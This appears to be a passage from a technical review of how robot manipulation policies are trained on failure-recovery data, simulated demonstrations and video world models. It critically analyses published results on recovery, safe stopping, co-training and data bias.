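The improvement depends on *u* being small. If a mistake is irreversible, every later step may cost 1 even with the expert in control, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

Step 3 is awkward for robot arms, because a person looking at a stored image cannot easily specify the right angle for every joint. In later versions such as HG-DAgger (2018), a person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong. Qi and colleagues point out that the person's work then grows with the number of failures. Running an unfinished policy on real hardware also creates the dangerous situations the policy is supposed to learn from.

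### Staging and sampling failures

A person can set up a failure without waiting for a robot to make one. Ge and colleagues had people set up failures and correct them with their own hands, recording only the corrections with head and wrist cameras. They collected about 517 usable recordings per operator hour, compared with 49 when an operator teleoperated a robot through the same kind of recovery. Both figures include time spent on setup, resets and discarded attempts.

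A human hand's path is not a valid robot command, so the method takes only a rough profile from it. For a short stretch of upcoming motion, it splits the movement into slow and fast components with a cosine transform and keeps the sizes of the four slowest. These four numbers, *c*, describe how much correction remains and how it unfolds, but not its direction. The policy learns to predict *c*, and also the probability *p* that the current scene calls for a correction. Both then adjust the internal features *H* from which it computes its actions:

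H′ = H + p × (H ⊙ Γ(c) + B(c))

Γ and B are learned functions, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. When *p* is near zero, the policy acts as it would without the correction. Teleoperated recoveries teach it which way to move and how to make contact.

The table gives completed trials out of 80, pooled over the four tasks. Every policy also trained on the 50 robot successes per task.

| Added training data per task | Normal start | Failure start |
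|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| 300 human successes | 36 | 0 |
| 300 human recoveries | 34 | 7 |
| 50 robot recoveries | 45 | 42 |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human successes | 51 | 52 |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries, no *c* or *p* | 57 | 57 |
| Same data, with *c* and *p* | 64 | 68 |

The 50 robot recoveries made the largest difference. Without *c* and *p*, human recoveries gave 57 completed trials from failure starts and human successes gave 52, a gap well within the noise. With *c* and *p*, the count for human recoveries rose to 68, although each policy comes from a single training run. The comparison at equal collection cost is more useful to a developer. Eighty robot recoveries gave 48 completed trials, 50 robot recoveries with 300 human ones gave 68, and 20 robot recoveries with 600 human ones gave 60.

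The test failures were of the same kinds as the training failures. A policy that has learned to retry a missed insertion may still be unable to recover from a tipped tube.

In *RESample*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoid staging by taking both the mistake and the correction from the policy. They first train a policy and a coverage function C(s, a) on successful demonstrations. The training target for C is 1 plus a discounted estimate of C at the next step, so a high value means the robot can continue for a long time on paths like those in the demonstrations. A second term in the loss lowers C for actions that the policy proposes but the demonstrations do not support.

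The policy then runs, and whenever the arm moves slowly with its gripper engaged, a sign of contact, the program samples several possible continuations from the same state. It gives each continuation two scores:

deviation = −(average C over the first part)

recovery = average C over the rest

Each continuation has a deviation score and a recovery score. The program selects the continuation whose lower score is highest, checks that it is executable and reaches a recoverable stretch, and adds it to the training data. This is meant to find continuations that leave familiar territory and come back. But as written, the rule balances the two scores only if they are on a common scale. Wherever C is positive, the deviation score is negative and always the lower one, so the recovery score doesn't affect the choice.

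On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the added data raised Diffusion Policy's average success rate from 77.0% to 89.0%. Two stronger policies gained about two points each, with their largest gains on long tasks, where one rose from 79.8% to 87.4%. On a real arm, the average success rate over four tasks rose from 40.0% to 56.3%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the coverage function. In a separate comparison on one LIBERO suite, the original policy succeeded in 68.5% of trials. Adding the same amount of data from ordinary rollouts gave 74.8%, injecting random actions gave 73.0%, and the coverage function gave 76.5%. The coverage function therefore accounts for 1.7 points of the 8-point gain, with ordinary rollouts as the baseline, and reliably telling 74.8% from 76.5% would take about 10,000 test episodes per policy. The main results list 89.0% for the same policy on the same suite,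 and Xue and colleagues do not explain the difference.

RESample can only record corrections that the policy already makes sometimes. If the policy never recovers from a dropped cup, more sampling will not produce an example of that recovery.

### Programs for recurring failures

Qi and colleagues have a language-model agent, GPT-6 Astra, write the corrections as programs. The agent groups a sample of failed simulation rollouts into failure modes. All rollouts in a group stall at the same stage of the task and show the same pattern, such as a two-armed robot standing in front of shut drawers with both hands full.

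For each failure mode, the agent writes a detector that finds the failure in recorded rollouts and marks both the state where it appears and an earlier state from which the robot could still have avoided it. The agent also writes a recovery program, using planned motions and simple skills, that has to complete the failed stage from these states. Qi and colleagues accept a program only if it succeeds on at least 70% of held-out states. The simulator then shifts the robot and the objects to create more states with the same failure, runs the program from each, and keeps the successful recoveries. The policy trains on equal shares of these recoveries and the original demonstrations, and the cycle repeats with the new policy's failures.

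After two rounds, average success rose from 79% to 93% on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin, from 79% to 91% on ten RoboCasa kitchen tasks, and from 23% to 34% on six long household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K. The agent did not assist the policy in these tests. Part of the improvement came from better recovery, since on RoboTwin the base policy recovered from 18% of the targeted failures that occurred, while the policy after one round recovered from 54%.

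Recovery data also goes out of date. When Qi and colleagues applied the first round's detectors to the improved policy's failures, the share that the detectors identified correctly fell from at least 94% to between 54% and 72%. The policy had started to fail in different ways. In a task that involved putting meat into a jar, it learned to take the jar out of the cabinet but then got stuck on the lid. After the next round, the main obstacle was fetching the sausage.

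### Amount, targeting and consistency

Added data might help simply because there is more of it. Qi and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot puts three soda cans into a bin. They trained versions of the same starting policy, each with 9 to 10 hours of a different kind of added data, and ran each version for 40 episodes. One kind was untargeted successes, half from successful rollouts of the original policy and half from human teleoperation.

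| Added data | Average share of goal conditions met | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 17 of 40 |
| Untargeted successes | 0.642 | 14 of 40 |
| Separate recovery program for each failure | 0.267 | 8 of 40 |
| Separate programs, plus shifted copies of each state | 0.483 | 15 of 40 |
| One program per failure mode | 0.758 | 20 of 40 |
| One program per failure mode, plus shifted copies | 0.84 | 23 of 40 |

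Adding more successes made no visible difference, but targeting the failures was not enough on its own. When each failure had its own program, the added data was just as targeted, yet the policy became much worse. Qi and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency between the programs. A robot with a movable base, a trunk and seven arm joints can bring its gripper to the same place in many ways, and programs written independently choose different ones. A policy that copies all of them gets contradictory examples for similar situations. DemInf favors predictable actions for the same reason.

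The comparison is small. The 95% interval on the difference between 23 and 14 successes runs from about 1 to 44 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 40 episodes are 20 set-ups run twice. The two data sets also differ in more than their starting states, since programs generated one while people and the old policy produced the other. A cleaner control would have used the same programs to demonstrate the task from ordinary states.

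EgoRecovery reports a similar result on a real robot, where training on 300 human successes per task left the recovery rate at zero and 50 robot recoveries raised it to about half. In RESample's comparison, however, ordinary rollouts gave most of the improvement. These results suggest that training data should include the states a policy reaches through its own errors, with consistent corrections. The evidence for using elaborate methods to choose among those states is weaker.

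### Measuring recovery

A normal success rate doesn't distinguish policies that rarely make mistakes from policies that recover from them. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does. Each of its 2,000 scenarios, split evenly between RoboTwin and LIBERO, starts partway through a simulated episode, after something has gone wrong. The errors come from a policy itself, random disturbances to its actions, or human operators. Three annotators mark when the deviation becomes lasting. To test a policy, the program resets the simulator, replays the recorded actions up to that moment, and gives the policy control with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps. The replayed gripper and objects must be within 2 mm of their original positions.

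A policy's success rate from normal starts was a poor predictor of its ability to recover. On LIBERO, a policy called UnifoLM completed 98.83% of trials from normal starts but only 48.00% from the deviations. Another, π0.5, completed fewer trials from normal starts (94.17%) but recovered in 64.40%, the best recovery rate of the six policies tested. On RoboTwin, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the scenarios taken from their own failures, while the best other policy recovered from 58% to 70% of the same scenarios. Some of that gap is a selection effect, since the scenarios were chosen because the original policy failed in them, but many of the states were recoverable.

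These percentages come from a filtered set of mistakes. Li and colleagues ran four reference policies five times each on every candidate scenario and kept it only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 trials succeeded. This filter removes the hardest cases as well as the easiest. A state from which the policies recover 5% of the time has about a 74% chance of being dropped, and a state from which they never recover is always dropped. All four reference policies are also among the six that the benchmark ranks on the same platform.

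Li and colleagues also used failed episodes as a source of labels. They had four policies run all 800 LIBERO training scenarios, assigned 0 to frames before the marked moment and 1 to later frames, and trained a vision-language model to tell them apart. When this monitor raised an alarm, the simulator went back 30 steps and π0.5 tried again, which raised its recovery rate from 64.4% to 77.0%. A real robot can't undo a spill by going back 30 steps, but it can hand control to a second policy for 30 steps, which gave a recovery rate of 75.5% in the simulator.

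### When the right action is to stop

A robot cannot safely recover from some states. If the gripper has closed on a person's finger, or a cracked glass is leaking onto a power strip, trying the task again can make things worse. The robot should instead abandon the task, move to a state that does no further harm, and call someone. Freezing is not always safe, because the right action depends on the situation. An arm pressing on a hand has to release the pressure, while one holding a hot pan has to keep its grip.

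Whether a robot should attempt recovery or abandon the task depends on how severe the possible harm is, as well as on the chance of success. With invented weights of 1 for a completed task, 0 for an abandoned one and −1,000 for an injury, a recovery attempt that works 85% of the time is worth making only if it injures someone less than about once in 1,200 attempts. Ge and colleagues did not measure injuries, but even 80 recovery trials without one would only put the injury rate below about 1 in 27.

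None of the data described here teaches a robot to stop. The reasons lie in how the researchers collect and score it:

- EgoRecovery accepts a recording only if it contains a complete corrective movement, and stretches with less than a centimetre of motion give no target for *c*. In testing, a robot that returns its arm to the starting pose fails the trial, just like one that knocks over the tube.
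- RESample discards continuations that do not return to familiar behaviour.
- RoboCoEvo keeps only recoveries that complete the failed stage of the task.
- RoboRecover leaves out irreversible damage and states in which the robot cannot continue properly. A policy that stops scores zero, and the monitor's alarm triggers another attempt.

Each choice makes sense for improving task success, but together they produce training data in which every mistake has a fix and the robot always carries on. A policy trained on this data might try harder when it should give up, although none of these studies tested for that. One of the faults RoboCoEvo trains away is standing still. In a bell-pressing task, hovering over the bell without pressing it caused 69% of the base policy's episodes to fail, and none after one round. That is an improvement, but a detector that looks only for a stalled arm could not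 tell this fault from a robot waiting for someone's hand to leave.

Teaching a robot to stop would require separate demonstrations in which an operator starts from an unsafe state, brings the robot to a safe condition and ends the episode. It would also require a test that scores a justified stop above completing the task harmfully. These projects already discard cases that could be used as starting material, such as RoboRecover's unsolved scenarios and the recovery programs' failed attempts. A person would have to review each case, because four policies may fail to recover from a state either because it is dangerous or because the policies are weak.

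## Scenes and demonstrations made in simulation

Recording recoveries and safe stops on a real robot is slow, and some of the situations are dangerous to stage. A simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and what a camera would see, can produce thousands of episodes without putting anyone at risk. Researchers have so far used simulators mainly to multiply successful demonstrations of ordinary tasks. This often raises the success rate on a real robot, but the generated episodes have the same gaps as their source demonstrations, as well as new ones.

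### The steps of the pipeline

1. **Build a scene.** The developer combines 3D models of a robot, furniture and objects, usually from a library. Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, a survey of Nvidia's simulator with a co-author from the company, list up to 50 robot models, more than 20 types of sensor, and human characters such as a worker and a doctor.
2. **Vary it.** A program changes the layout, objects, lighting, surfaces and cameras. Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, describe each task in a formal language that states which objects are present, where they may start and what counts as success. A program can then write thousands of such descriptions.
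3. **Produce a trajectory.** A person steers the simulated arm, a planner computes a path, or a program adapts an earlier demonstration.
4. **Check success.** The simulator tracks every object's position, so a program can test whether the cup is on the tray and discard the episode if it is not.
5. **Render.** The simulator draws the camera images. It can redraw a stored motion from a different viewpoint later.
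6. **Co-train.** The developer trains one policy on a mixture of simulated and real episodes.

If a scene has only one movable object, the policy can succeed without using the instruction. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts several plausible objects and destinations in every scene.

### Domain randomisation

A simulated kitchen never looks or behaves exactly like the real one. Domain randomisation addresses this by drawing the simulator's settings at random for each episode. Let ξ stand for all the settings, such as lamp position, table colour, camera angle and friction, and let P be the range the developer draws them from. Training then minimises

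E[L(θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from P

where L(θ; ξ) is the policy's loss on episodes generated with settings ξ. If P includes the real kitchen's values, the policy should treat the real kitchen as one more variation.

Choosing P is the difficult part. A narrow range may miss the real friction of a tray. A wide range gives the policy contradictory examples, because the right push on a slippery tray is wrong on a rough one, and the two can look the same on camera. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, note that finding suitable ranges can take careful tuning and much human work. Randomisation also affects only the quantities that have a setting, so varying colour and friction does not add scenes with a hand in the workspace.

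### MimicGen

Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, introduced a way of adapting old demonstrations that much later work builds on. A person records about ten demonstrations of a task, and a program does the rest:

1. It cuts each demonstration into segments that each concern one object, such as grasping a mug and then putting it in a drawer. The developer supplies the order of these subtasks.
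2. It creates a new scene with the objects in different places.
3. It picks a recorded segment and moves the gripper's path so that it keeps the same position relative to the object. Let O be the object's recorded pose (its position and orientation), O′ its new pose and C a recorded target for the gripper, each written as a 4×4 matrix. The new target is C′ = O′O⁻¹C. Here O⁻¹C is the gripper's pose as seen from the object, and multiplying by O′ puts it back into the new scene. If the mug has moved 10 cm to the right without turning, every target moves 10 cm to the right.
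4. The robot moves in a straight line to the start of the segment and replays it, with a little noise added to the actions. The program repeats this for each segment.
5. It keeps the episode only if the whole task succeeded.

Mandlekar and colleagues generated more than 50,000 demonstrations for 18 tasks from about 200 human ones. A policy trained on ten human demonstrations fitted a square nut over a peg in 11.3% of simulated trials, while one trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations succeeded in 90.7%. In most comparisons, 200 demonstrations generated from ten human ones worked about as well as 200 human ones. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 1,000 to 5,000 improved performance only a little.

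Results on a real arm were weaker. In 50 trials per task, the policies succeeded 36% of the time at stacking blocks and 14% of the time at a coffee-machine task, while policies trained only on the source demonstrations never succeeded. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the cause was the straight-line moves, which they had lengthened from 5 steps to 50 to protect the hardware. The camera image shows no reason for such a move, so a policy has trouble learning it.

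Wilcox and colleagues extended the method by combining segments from a shared library to generate demonstrations of tasks nobody has performed. They also optimise the paths, because the original method produces sweeping motions and self-collisions when objects move far. Their single-arm training set has 7,000 generated demonstrations across 70 tasks. The best policy succeeded in 62.8% of simulated trials on those tasks with new distracting objects, but in only 26.4% with object categories absent from training.

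They also recorded whether a policy that failed its assigned task completed a different one. The language-following rate is the share of completed tasks that were the assigned ones. For the best policy, it fell from 87.6% on the training tasks to 44.1% on new categories. Together with the success rate, this implies that the robot completed a wrong task in about a third of the trials with new categories. Completing the wrong task can be more dangerous than doing nothing, for example if the robot pours from the wrong bottle.

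The new categories were not inherently harder. In the two-armed version of the benchmark, GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model, controlled the robot without training on the demonstrations. It succeeded in 52.4% of trials with new categories and 41.2% of trials on the training tasks. The highest success rates among the trained policies were 26.1% and 68.7%, respectively.

### Filtering human video through a simulator

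A simulator can also show which human movements a robot can copy. *Imitating What Works* (Zhai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tracks an object's pose through a video of a person handling it. A simulated robot then tests preset grasps on the object and, after each one, tries to move the object along the recorded path. The program labels each combination of grasp and path by whether the robot could carry it out, and drops the path if every grasp fails.

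The policy learns from the remaining videos to predict the object's path and to score grasps. On the real robot, separate software proposes stable grasps, and the robot uses the policy's scores to choose one that allows the rest of the motion. A firm underhand grip on a door handle, for instance, can make the handle hard to turn. Zhai and colleagues trained policies for four real tasks without robot demonstrations. When they left out the filtering, tracking errors and unsuitable grasps led to high failure rates.

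The filter can miss unsafe grasps because the simulator rigidly attaches the object to the gripper as soon as the gripper reaches its grasp pose. This tests whether the arm can follow the path, but not whether an object such as a wet glass would slip. The policy is also open-loop, meaning it doesn't use later images to correct its planned motion, so it can't respond to a hand that enters the scene after the motion has begun.

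### Mixing simulated and real data

Co-training adds a weight to the usual behaviour cloning loss:

L = α × L(simulated) + (1 − α) × L(real)

Here α is the chance that a training sample comes from the simulator. Maddukuri and colleagues tested this on a robot arm in a kitchen, with 50 real demonstrations per task, and on a humanoid at a table, with 20. They used simulated data from "digital cousins", which are scenes built with the same kinds of objects and the same goal as the real task but without matching it exactly. They also used existing simulation data made for other purposes.

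| Training data | Sink | Cabinet | Close door | Cup | Milk | Pouring | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 44% | 38% | 10% | 65% | 50% | 65% | 45.3% |
| Real and digital cousins | 67% | 72% | 100% | 95% | 70% | 85% | 81.1% |
| Real and existing simulation | 58% | 53% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 76.8% |
| All three | 72% | 72% | 100% | 85% | 80% | 90% | 83.2% |

The door task contributes much of the average gain. Without it, the mean rises from 52.4% to 79.8%, a gain of 27 points instead of 38. That gain is still large, and every task improved.

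Simulation also helped where real demonstrations were missing. Maddukuri and colleagues removed the real demonstrations in which the object started in the middle of the workspace, then tested the robots with the object there. Adding digital cousins, which still covered the middle, raised success from 11% to 28% on the arm and from 43% to 100% on the humanoid.

The best mixture for the cup task was 99% simulated, close to the 98% that would come from simply pooling the task's 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. If the episodes are about equally long, a 99% share gives each real demonstration half the weight of a simulated one, and a 99.9% share gives it about a twentieth. As the simulated share rose beyond 99%, success fell from 95% to as low as 60%. An even split, which gives each real demonstration 50 times the weight of a simulated one, was also worse than 99%.

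*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied in more depth a single task, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a marked position. A person recorded the real demonstrations, and a planner computed up to 2,000 simulated ones. Each policy had 20 trials on the real robot.

| Real demonstrations | Successes, real data only | Successes, best mixture |
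|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With 150 real demonstrations, the policy trained only on real data succeeded in all 20 trials, so the test could not show a gain from co-training. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 200 trials per policy, using a second simulator in place of the real world. Co-training helped even with 150 demonstrations from the target environment, but the benefit of adding simulated data levelled off.

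They also fitted a formula to the average squared error of the predicted actions on held-out demonstrations:

error ∝ S^(−0.285) × R^(−0.587)

Doubling the number of demonstrations from the target environment cuts the action error by 33%, while doubling the number of simulated demonstrations cuts it by 18%. Matching one doubling of target-environment data would take about 4.2 times as much simulated data. These results apply to one task and one pair of simulators. Action error is a reasonable measure, since Allshire and colleagues found that a similar error correlated with real-world performance.

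These experiments measured only task success, not safety.

### Which differences between simulation and reality matter

The second simulator also let Wei and colleagues vary one difference at a time. Shifts in object colour mattered least. Errors in physics and in the task itself mattered more, and a policy trained with exactly matching physics did 15.5% better than one trained with the smallest physics error they tested. This result comes from pushing, where the outcome depends on friction throughout. Wei and colleagues expect physics errors to matter less in tasks with a firm grasp.

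The policy succeeded slightly less often when the simulated images matched the target images perfectly. The two environments had different physics, so they required different actions. Without a visual difference, the policy could not distinguish them. Giving it a label for the environment restored performance. When the physics also matched, removing the visual difference helped.

Real runs showed the same separation. One policy had trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones, but most of its actions in the real world were closest to those in the real demonstrations. The simulated ones mainly supplied actions for situations missing from the real data.

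If a hazard such as a hand is so rare that no real recording shows it, the policy may rely on simulated examples. But because the policy has also learned to behave differently in simulation and the real world, it may stop for a hand only in simulation. Wei and colleagues did not test this.

Camera position affected results in several studies. When Maddukuri and colleagues left the simulated camera in its default position instead of roughly matching the real one, success fell from 67% to 56% on the sink task and from 95% to 70% on the cup task. Saxena and colleagues generated nearly a million simulated trajectories from about 500 human demonstrations to compare kinds of variation. In one experiment, the robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. The co-training data matched the target task in all respects but one, and the researchers varied one factor at a time.

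| What did not match | Target data only | Little variation added | Varied cameras | Varied object textures | Varied object positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 16.7% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| Object texture | 30.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Table texture | 43.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Object position | 10.0% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 56.7% |

Varying the cameras helped in every row of the table, while varying object textures made little difference. But the lighting and object shapes stayed the same, and a robot that can find a bowl of any colour may still fail to notice a gloved hand, so this result does not show that appearance is unimportant for safety.

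More variety can also do harm. Saxena and colleagues co-trained policies for six real tasks on all of DROID, a collection of real recordings from many laboratories. These policies moved the robots erratically and failed every trial, while policies trained only on the target demonstrations succeeded in 5% to 60% of trials. Co-training helped when the researchers selected only the DROID recordings with the right object or skill and a similar camera or object position, with success rates of up to 85%.

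DROID is real data, so a sim-to-real gap cannot explain this failure. Saxena and colleagues think the policies learned motions irrelevant to the task. Maddukuri and colleagues benefited from a broad collection, but they had redrawn its images to match their real cameras, which is much harder to do with recorded video. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) likewise concludes that variety in environments and objects is crucial, while other kinds of variety may matter less or even confuse the policy.

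### Ten thousand variants of a hundred episodes

Generated variants add episodes to a data set but don't add independent observations. At the rate assumed earlier, one hand in 2,000 episodes, 100 real episodes have a 95% chance of containing no hand. If a program turns each of them into 100 variants with new colours, lighting and object positions, the data set has 10,000 episodes and still a 95% chance of containing no hand. The chance was 0.7% for 10,000 independent recordings.

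Both sets contain five episodes with a hand on average, but the generated set usually contains none. In the remaining 5% of cases it contains at least 100, nearly always copies of a single encounter, with the same hand arriving from the same side at the same point in the task.

Even a source demonstration that happened to include a colleague's hand could mislead a policy trained with MimicGen. If the operator paused for the hand, MimicGen would store the pause as part of the gripper's path and replay it in scenes without a hand. The policy would then learn to wait for no visible reason. People often record source demonstrations in a simulator, where no colleague can reach into the scene.

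Generation can also draw most episodes from only a few source demonstrations. In one gear-assembly data set, Mandlekar and colleagues found that more than 850 of the 1,000 episodes came from just three of the ten sources. A standard measure of this imbalance is the effective number of sources, 1/Σw², where w is each source's share of the episodes. It equals ten if all ten contribute equally, but is at most about four for the gear data. Any quirk of those three recordings, such as a path close to the edge of the table, appears in hundreds of episodes.

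### What the success check removes

The success check changes the data in another way. Let p(x) be the share of attempts that start from situation x, and s(x) the chance that the replay succeeds there. The share of x in the kept data is

p(x)s(x) / Σ p(x′)s(x′)

where the sum runs over all situations x′. As an invented example, half of the objects start near the edge of the table, where replay succeeds 20% of the time, and half start near the centre, where it succeeds 80% of the time. The kept shares are proportional to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so edge positions fall from 50% of the attempts to 20% of the data. Objects near an edge are also the ones most likely to fall.

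A developer who asks for 1,000 successes gets 1,000 either way, so the shift is not visible in the total. One remedy is a quota of 500 successes from each area, which would take 2,500 attempts at the edge and 625 at the centre, instead of 2,000 in total. Another is to give rarer situations more weight in training, but this repeats the same few episodes. Neither remedy works if s(x) is zero.

Mandlekar and colleagues checked for this bias by dividing the possible starting positions into bins and counting how many appeared in the kept data. Coverage ranged from 98.8% for a coffee task to 43.5% for an assembly task. These figures overstate the bias somewhat, because some bins stay empty by chance. In the Threading task, which had 729 bins, 1,000 episodes spread evenly at random would fill only about 75%. The measured coverage of 71% is only slightly below that. The 61.2% coverage for a harder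 version points to a real loss if that version had the same number of bins.

Lost coverage does not always produce a weak policy. In the gear task, replay succeeded in only 8.2% of attempts, but a policy trained on the successes completed 76.0% of its simulated trials. Either replay failed roughly at random, which leaves little bias, or the policy learned to handle positions that the data rarely contained. This result is good evidence about nearby object positions but much weaker evidence about a different kind of event, such as a hand entering the scene.

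A replayed path does not react to anything, so adding a simulated hand would not by itself produce examples of stopping. A check that counts touching the hand as a failure keeps only the episodes in which the arm happened to miss it, while a check that tests only the cup's state also keeps episodes in which the arm hit the hand. Mandlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can accept collisions because it tests only whether the task succeeded. In DiscoDemo, fewer than a third of successful simulated demonstrations passed the contact checks, which suggests that the problem can be large.

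### Hazards that simulators model poorly

Simulators differ in the materials they support. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, Gazebo handles only rigid objects, MuJoCo adds deformable objects and cloth, and Isaac Sim also adds fluids. Having a feature does not make it accurate, though, and several hazards depend on details that are hard to get right:

- **Contact.** Small errors in friction or stiffness can decide whether a glass slips or breaks. A rigid model of a finger also gives little information about how much pressure would injure a real one.
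- **Soft objects and liquids.** Maddukuri and colleagues name both as difficult to simulate accurately. A gripper that snags a cable or spills water onto a power strip involves one or the other.
- **People.** A simulated worker follows a program. A real one may snatch a hand away, or reach towards the robot to catch a falling cup.
- **Sensor faults.** Simulated images arrive clean and on time unless a developer programs smears, delays or lost frames. In Maddukuri and colleagues' study, the simulated camera lacked the real one's fisheye distortion and co-training still worked, but a constant distortion is much easier to tolerate than a camera that freezes.

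An inaccurate simulator can also produce unsafe demonstrations, for example by letting the arm press too hard without consequence.

Developers reply that they can narrow these gaps by calibrating the simulator against the real world, an approach known as real-to-sim. In the simplest version, a robot performs a set of movements while cameras record the result. A program then searches for the simulator settings φ that minimise

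Σ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t; φ)‖²

where x(t) is the position of the objects at time t. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a more ambitious system that reconstructs the robot, sensors, objects and surroundings as an interactive scene. In one demonstration, two arms pack a box in simulation and in reality with the same sequence of commands, and the objects move in closely matching ways. The company claims that policies trained entirely in such scenes work directly on several kinds of real robot. It also concedes that shape, weight and friction may be uncertain and that simple models cannot fully capture how cables, packaging and tools deform. Its answer is to combine different modelling techniques according to what matters for each task.

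Wei and colleagues' result supports matching a simulator's physics to the real world, but calibration can recover only what can be inferred from the recorded movements. The force needed to push a cup slowly across a table is roughly μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A heavy cup on a smooth table and a light cup on a rough one can therefore require the same force, and the developer has to lift the cup to tell them apart. A simulator that reproduces slow pushing may also be wrong about a fast collision. Developers cannot injure people to calibrate a model of the gripper closing on a finger, but they could close it on a padded force sensor, which would at least test the predicted force.

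## Training data from video world models

A simulator needs a 3D model and physical settings for everything in a scene. A video world model instead learns from recordings how scenes change, so it can show a towel folding or water spilling without anyone writing equations for cloth or fluid. Developers use these models to generate demonstrations and to provide environments where a policy learns by trial and error. Either way, the policy can learn from generated events that would not happen with a real robot.

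### From noise to video

The world models described here are diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A training step takes a real video *x*, in compressed form, and mixes it with noise ε:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x + τε

Here τ runs from 0 (the clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The model u receives this mixture and some conditions *c*, such as the first frame, and training minimises the average of

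‖u(x_τ, τ, c) − (ε − x)‖²

where ε − x is the direction from the video to the noise. To generate a video, a program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards. The loss covers the whole picture. Whether the fingers hold a cup or close just beside it may change only a few pixels, even though it decides whether the task succeeds.

A developer can give the model either an instruction or a sequence of robot actions, and either way ends up with a video paired with actions. Given an instruction, the model generates a video of the motion, and the developer then has to work out which actions would produce it. Those actions may be wrong. Given actions, the model generates a video of what they lead to, but the video may show a result that the actions would not have.

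### The DreamGen pipeline

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, start from an instruction:

1. **Adapt the video model to one robot.** They took WAN2.1, a general video model, and trained it further on recordings of the target robot. For a GR1 humanoid, these were 2,884 pick-and-place recordings from one laboratory. They trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, to preserve what the model had learned from internet video.
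2. **Generate videos.** The model receives a photograph of a new starting scene and an instruction, such as to pour water on a plant.
3. **Recover the actions.** An inverse dynamics model takes two frames and predicts the actions that lead from one to the other. It learns this from robot recordings, where the actions are known. A program slides it along the generated video one step at a time.
4. **Train the policy.** Behaviour cloning then treats the video and the recovered actions as a demonstration. The robot's joint positions are missing, so the program fills them with zeros.

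Jang and colleagues first used the pipeline to add data for tasks that already had demonstrations. The table shows average success over 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa.

| Original demonstrations per task | Originals only | With 240,000 generated episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

Training on generated episodes alone gave 20.6%. The generated data helped at every level, but going from 30 to 100 original demonstrations per task helped about twice as much. The first row may also overstate the method's benefit. The video model had learned from 1,200 human demonstrations, while the policy had only 720 originals, so some of the gain could come from the extra demonstrations. Generating the 240,000 episodes took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per episode.

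On the real GR1, the researchers used 10 to 25 real demonstrations for each of four tasks, including hammering and folding. Adding 300 generated episodes per task raised the average score from 37% to 46%. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations per task, without generated data, scored 69%. A second type of policy improved on average too, but its hammering score fell from 35% to 15%. Each task had ten trials, and picking up the hammer earned half credit, so that drop could be chance.

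Jang and colleagues also tested the robot on tasks it had no demonstrations of. They generated 50 episodes for each of 14 new behaviours, such as opening a laptop or watering flowers, and trained the policy only on those. It scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the pick-and-place recordings. In ten new environments, the policy averaged 28.5% across 13 tasks, while the baseline scored zero on all of them.

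Partial credit makes these scores hard to interpret. The baseline scored 40% on the pouring task because picking up the bottle earned half a mark. The new policy scored 55%, which could mean it poured in anywhere from 10% to 55% of trials. Still, the rises from 0% to 55% at using a vacuum cleaner and from 0% to 90% at hitting a keyboard are hard to explain without some transfer from the generated videos.

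### DreamDojo and human video

The GR1 recordings showed only pick-and-place, so the video model must have learned what pouring looks like from other data. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) use much more human video, training Nvidia's world model on 44,711 hours of first-person recordings before adapting it to particular robots.

DreamDojo predicts the results of actions, but human video has no action labels, so the researchers trained a second network to generate them. Its encoder compares two consecutive frames and compresses the difference into 32 numbers, called a latent action. Its decoder reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Since 32 numbers cannot hold a whole picture, they mainly describe what moved. A possible weakness is that the label could also include part of the action's outcome, such as a cup falling.

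DreamDojo learns to predict video from latent actions. To adapt it to a robot, the researchers replace its action input layer and train the whole model on that robot's recordings and real commands. Latent actions worked nearly as well as hand movements measured with special gloves. The gain from human video was modest by pixel accuracy, equivalent to roughly 7% less squared error in one comparison, but more noticeable to viewers. In unfamiliar scenes, 12 volunteers preferred the physics of the largest DreamDojo model to that of the model it started from in 73.5% of comparisons.

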